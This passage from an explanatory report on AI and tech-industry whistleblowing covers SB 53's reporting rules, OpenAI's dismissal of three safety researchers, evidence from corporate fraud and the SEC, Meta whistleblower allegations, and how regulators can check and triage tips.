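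SB 53 is more specific about reports inside a company than about reports to the state. Large developers must offer an anonymous process, update the reporter every month and inform their directors every quarter. LawAI finds that someone who reports to the attorney general has no comparable guarantee of confidentiality, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of these reports, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Outsiders may then learn how many employees have used the law.

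### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the company's explanation that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

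The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

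Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the three researchers shared and which policies applied. Both could be partly right, since an employee may be allowed to speak to an evaluator and still send something the rules forbid. But colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably tell the next evaluator less, whichever account is right.

The law gives such employees little protection. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. The Senate bill would protect reports to anyone "working for the employer" who seems to have authority to investigate. That might include an evaluator the company had hired, but a court would have to decide. Until legislators settle this, a written agreement between the developer and the evaluator could allow staff to answer the evaluator's questions, specify which details they must leave out,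 and guarantee that nobody will lose a job over an honest mistake. The evaluator could then publish those terms with its findings.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, so the two pieces are not independent opinions. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

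### How much insiders reveal

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed most of the frauds, but employees brought 17 per cent to light, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

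Employees revealed only 17 per cent of the frauds in the study, although they had better access to information than anyone else. The consequences of speaking up may explain why. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Financial rewards helped to overcome this deterrent. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries.

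These figures cover only frauds that eventually came out, so they don't measure the share of all fraud that insiders report. Insiders may also be less useful as a source on AI risk. An accountant knows a false invoice is wrong, but an engineer who sees a strange test result may not know whether it matters.

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In the year to September 2024, it received almost 25,000 tips and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people. Two people sent over 14,000 of those tips between them, so the total is a poor measure of how much wrongdoing insiders saw. Even excluding their tips, the SEC made less than one award for every 200 tips. But awards usually come years after the tip, and many useful tips never lead to a large penalty.

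Legislators could reward AI whistleblowers as the SEC does, with a share of the penalty. But reporting a danger that breaks no rule would lead to no penalty, so those whistleblowers would have only protection from retaliation unless the government paid them from another fund.

One disclosure can also make the next one harder. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave Congress internal research on teenagers' mental health. Sattizahn and Savage say Meta responded by tightening its control over research. Savage doubts she could have published her early 2022 reports in 2023. A regulator that receives a leaked study should consider requiring the firm to continue that line of research, because the firm may otherwise decide it is safer not to know what the research would find.

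### Checking a tip

A whistleblower may be wrong. For example, a researcher who saw a dangerous result may not know that another team fixed the fault a month later. Some whistleblowers are also angry with their employers, but this proves little, because people punished for raising accurate concerns will be angry too. As with Anthropic's warnings, a whistleblower's motive matters less than whether someone independent can check the claim.

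Sattizahn's most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025) reports his account that a teenage boy said strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger sibling through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations. Meta's spokesperson said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn answered that the researchers had not collected the information directly from a child under 13, and that the mother had consented.

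Officials could check both accounts against other evidence. They could look for the consent form, compare dated drafts of the report with the final version, and question anyone else who attended the interview without Sattizahn present. Logs might show who deleted the recording and when. Sattizahn's account would be much stronger if an early draft contained the allegation and the final one did not. Meta's explanation would be more credible if the company routinely deleted similar recordings, including harmless ones.

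Six sworn declarations are stronger evidence than one only to the extent that the six people saw different things. If all of them had heard about a deletion from the same colleague, officials would still have one source. Officials should ask each person what they saw directly and what they heard from others.

Courts test testimony more harshly than Senate hearings do, because the company's lawyers can cross-examine the witness. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, another former Meta employee, testified in a trial over social media addiction that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). His account fits what Sattizahn and Savage described, but testimony about Meta's culture cannot confirm that the company deleted a particular recording.

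Firms reasonably fear that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets or details that would help a criminal. A secure channel to a regulator reduces this risk, since an employee with no safe way to report a concern may go to a journalist instead. The regulator has to earn trust in the channel by limiting who can open a report and keeping a record of everyone who does.

A shortage of investigators is harder to fix, but sorting the tips first helps. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 tips a year, of which 50 describe a real and serious problem, and has enough staff to investigate 100. If it picks 100 at random, it will find about five of the 50. Now suppose an official first sets aside every tip that lacks a checkable detail, such as a date, a document or the name of a system. If 40 of the serious tips and 95 of the others remain, investigating 100 of those 135 will find about 30 of the serious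 ones. The ten serious tips that were set aside may come from frightened people who left out details to protect themselves, so officials should use the encrypted mailbox to ask for more information before closing a file.

The investigation itself can expose the source. If the regulator asked the lender in the earlier example for its abandoned test on 5,000 loan applications, the firm would know that one of a few people had talked. The regulator could instead ask for every test the firm had run on its lending models in the past two years, with dates and results, and send the same request to several other lenders.
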